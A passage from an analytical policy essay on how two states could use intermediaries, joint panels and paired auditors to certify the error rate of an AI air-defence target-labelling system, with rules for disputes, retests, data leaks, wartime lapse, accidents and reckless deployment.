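Reputation can also keep an intermediary honest. According to *The Honest Broker*, repeated dealings can make up for a limited amount of bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue that democratic mediators have more to lose from lying because their countries' media are more likely to expose them. This safeguard is weaker when the evidence is secret. Switzerland's knowledge of the Crypto AG operation, for example, stayed hidden for more than 25 years.

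In all these models, listeners have only the mediator's word to go on. The models matter more for human judgements, such as which recorded flights to use, than for error counts from a sealed computer.

#### Joint panels and paired auditors

Kydd's 2003 argument supports a panel on which B's nominee must approve every pass. The nominee has no wish to favour A, so B can believe a favourable verdict. If B thought there was a 2% chance that A had bought the nominee, a pass would raise B's belief to about 81%, compared with 73% after a pass from the suspect intermediary.

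To stop B's nominee from refusing every pass without giving a reason, the panel could require each objection to name a specific recording and rule for an arbitrator to check. The nominee could still object to every recording, but the arbitrator would soon notice.

With paired auditors, B should give the most weight to a verdict that goes against the bias of the auditor who gave it, and a certificate should never be based on a pass from A's auditor alone.

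The benefit of repeated dealings may fade towards the end of a contract, when the auditor has less future work to protect. A and B could stagger the terms so that the two auditors never leave in the same year.

### When the arrangement breaks down

A and B need rules for a breakdown before they run the first test, because afterwards each will prefer whatever rule suits its case.

#### Challenges and retests

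Either state might dispute a verdict. A could complain that a recording was corrupt, or B could say that its aircraft had detected signs of different software. An arbitrator could compare the sealed records with their fingerprints and decide whether the intermediary had followed the procedure. Neither state should be able to change the claim or the pass mark during a challenge. Otherwise, B could use a series of challenges to extract the secrets protected by the limits on repeated questions.

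A retest would be fairer to A but would weaken the certificate. Under the no-errors rule, a system with a tenth of the claimed error rate would fail 26% of the time. Suppose that after a single error, A could run another 1,747 trials, for 4,742 in all, and pass if there were no more errors. That system would then fail only about 7% of the time. But a system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it would have two ways to pass. A and B could accept that or demand more trials. They should not discard the first results and start again.

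#### A leak of the data

If somebody stole A's failure cases, the certificate would still be accurate, but A would probably have to change the system quickly. The intermediary should tell both states about the theft and, once A installs new software, mark the certificate as expired.

A would want to suspend testing while it looked for whoever was responsible for the leak. But A could also invent a leak to postpone a failing verdict indefinitely, so the intermediary should tell B after perhaps 90 days that no certificate is in force.

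#### Retaliation and war

If both states were certifying their systems, one missing certificate could end the arrangement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements in which states would use special features on AI chips to show that they were keeping agreed rules, but the chips would not enforce those rules. Each state would know that if it stopped proving its compliance, the others would retaliate, probably by ceasing to verify and comply themselves. This threat might keep both states honest, but an accidental delay could also trigger retaliation. A grace period for late certificates would reduce that risk.

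The arrangement would lose most of its usefulness in a war, because A would switch to wartime settings that the certificate did not cover and the intermediary could not safely inspect launchers. The certificate should lapse automatically when fighting starts, because if A or the intermediary had to cancel it beforehand, B might take that as a sign that an attack was coming.

The two states would also have to decide what happens to the files. A would want to destroy all copies of its model and failure records held outside its territory. The intermediary could keep the fingerprints, which would let it check A's logs after the war without holding anything useful to an enemy.

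#### An accident with a certified system

Suppose version 4.2 labels an airliner hostile and A's crew shoots it down. The wrong label would not prove the certificate false, since even a system that met the claim could produce one about every five days. But B would have good reason to lose confidence. If such an accident were ten times as likely with an unsafe system as with a safe one, B's belief that the system was safe would fall from 73% to 21%.

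The agreement should specify which facts from A's sealed logs the intermediary may publish after a fatal incident. Otherwise A could cite the certificate in its defence while withholding evidence that the cause was something the certificate didn't cover.

A should remain fully responsible for the deaths. If a certificate reduced A's liability, A would have less reason to look for faults the test had missed.

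### Reckless deployment and unproven systems

A certificate could also make an accident more likely. If A's peacetime crews relaxed because the system had passed, and caught only 95% of its errors instead of 99%, the number of airliners in danger would rise fivefold. The software would have to make one-fifth as many errors to offset this. A might also deploy the system in more places or give its crews less time to decide. B could become careless too, for example by keeping its airliners on their usual routes during a crisis.

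The list of what the certificate does not cover would help if commanders and airlines read it. Making the certificate depend on how A uses the system would be a stronger safeguard. The certificate could lapse if A reduced the number of operators or the minimum time they have to decide, though B would have trouble checking either.

Certificates may also show B which of A's systems are unproven. If A certified its air defences in the north but not in the south, B's planners might look for weaknesses in the south. They might even decide to destroy the southern system at the start of a crisis because they thought it erratic, which is the danger A wanted to avoid.

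A could reduce this risk by starting with a component that all its systems share, such as the checkpoint at the launcher. For everything else, A and B could draw lots to decide the order of testing. B could then infer nothing from a system's lack of a certificate until that system's turn came. After that, A would have to pass the test, withdraw the system or accept B's suspicion.
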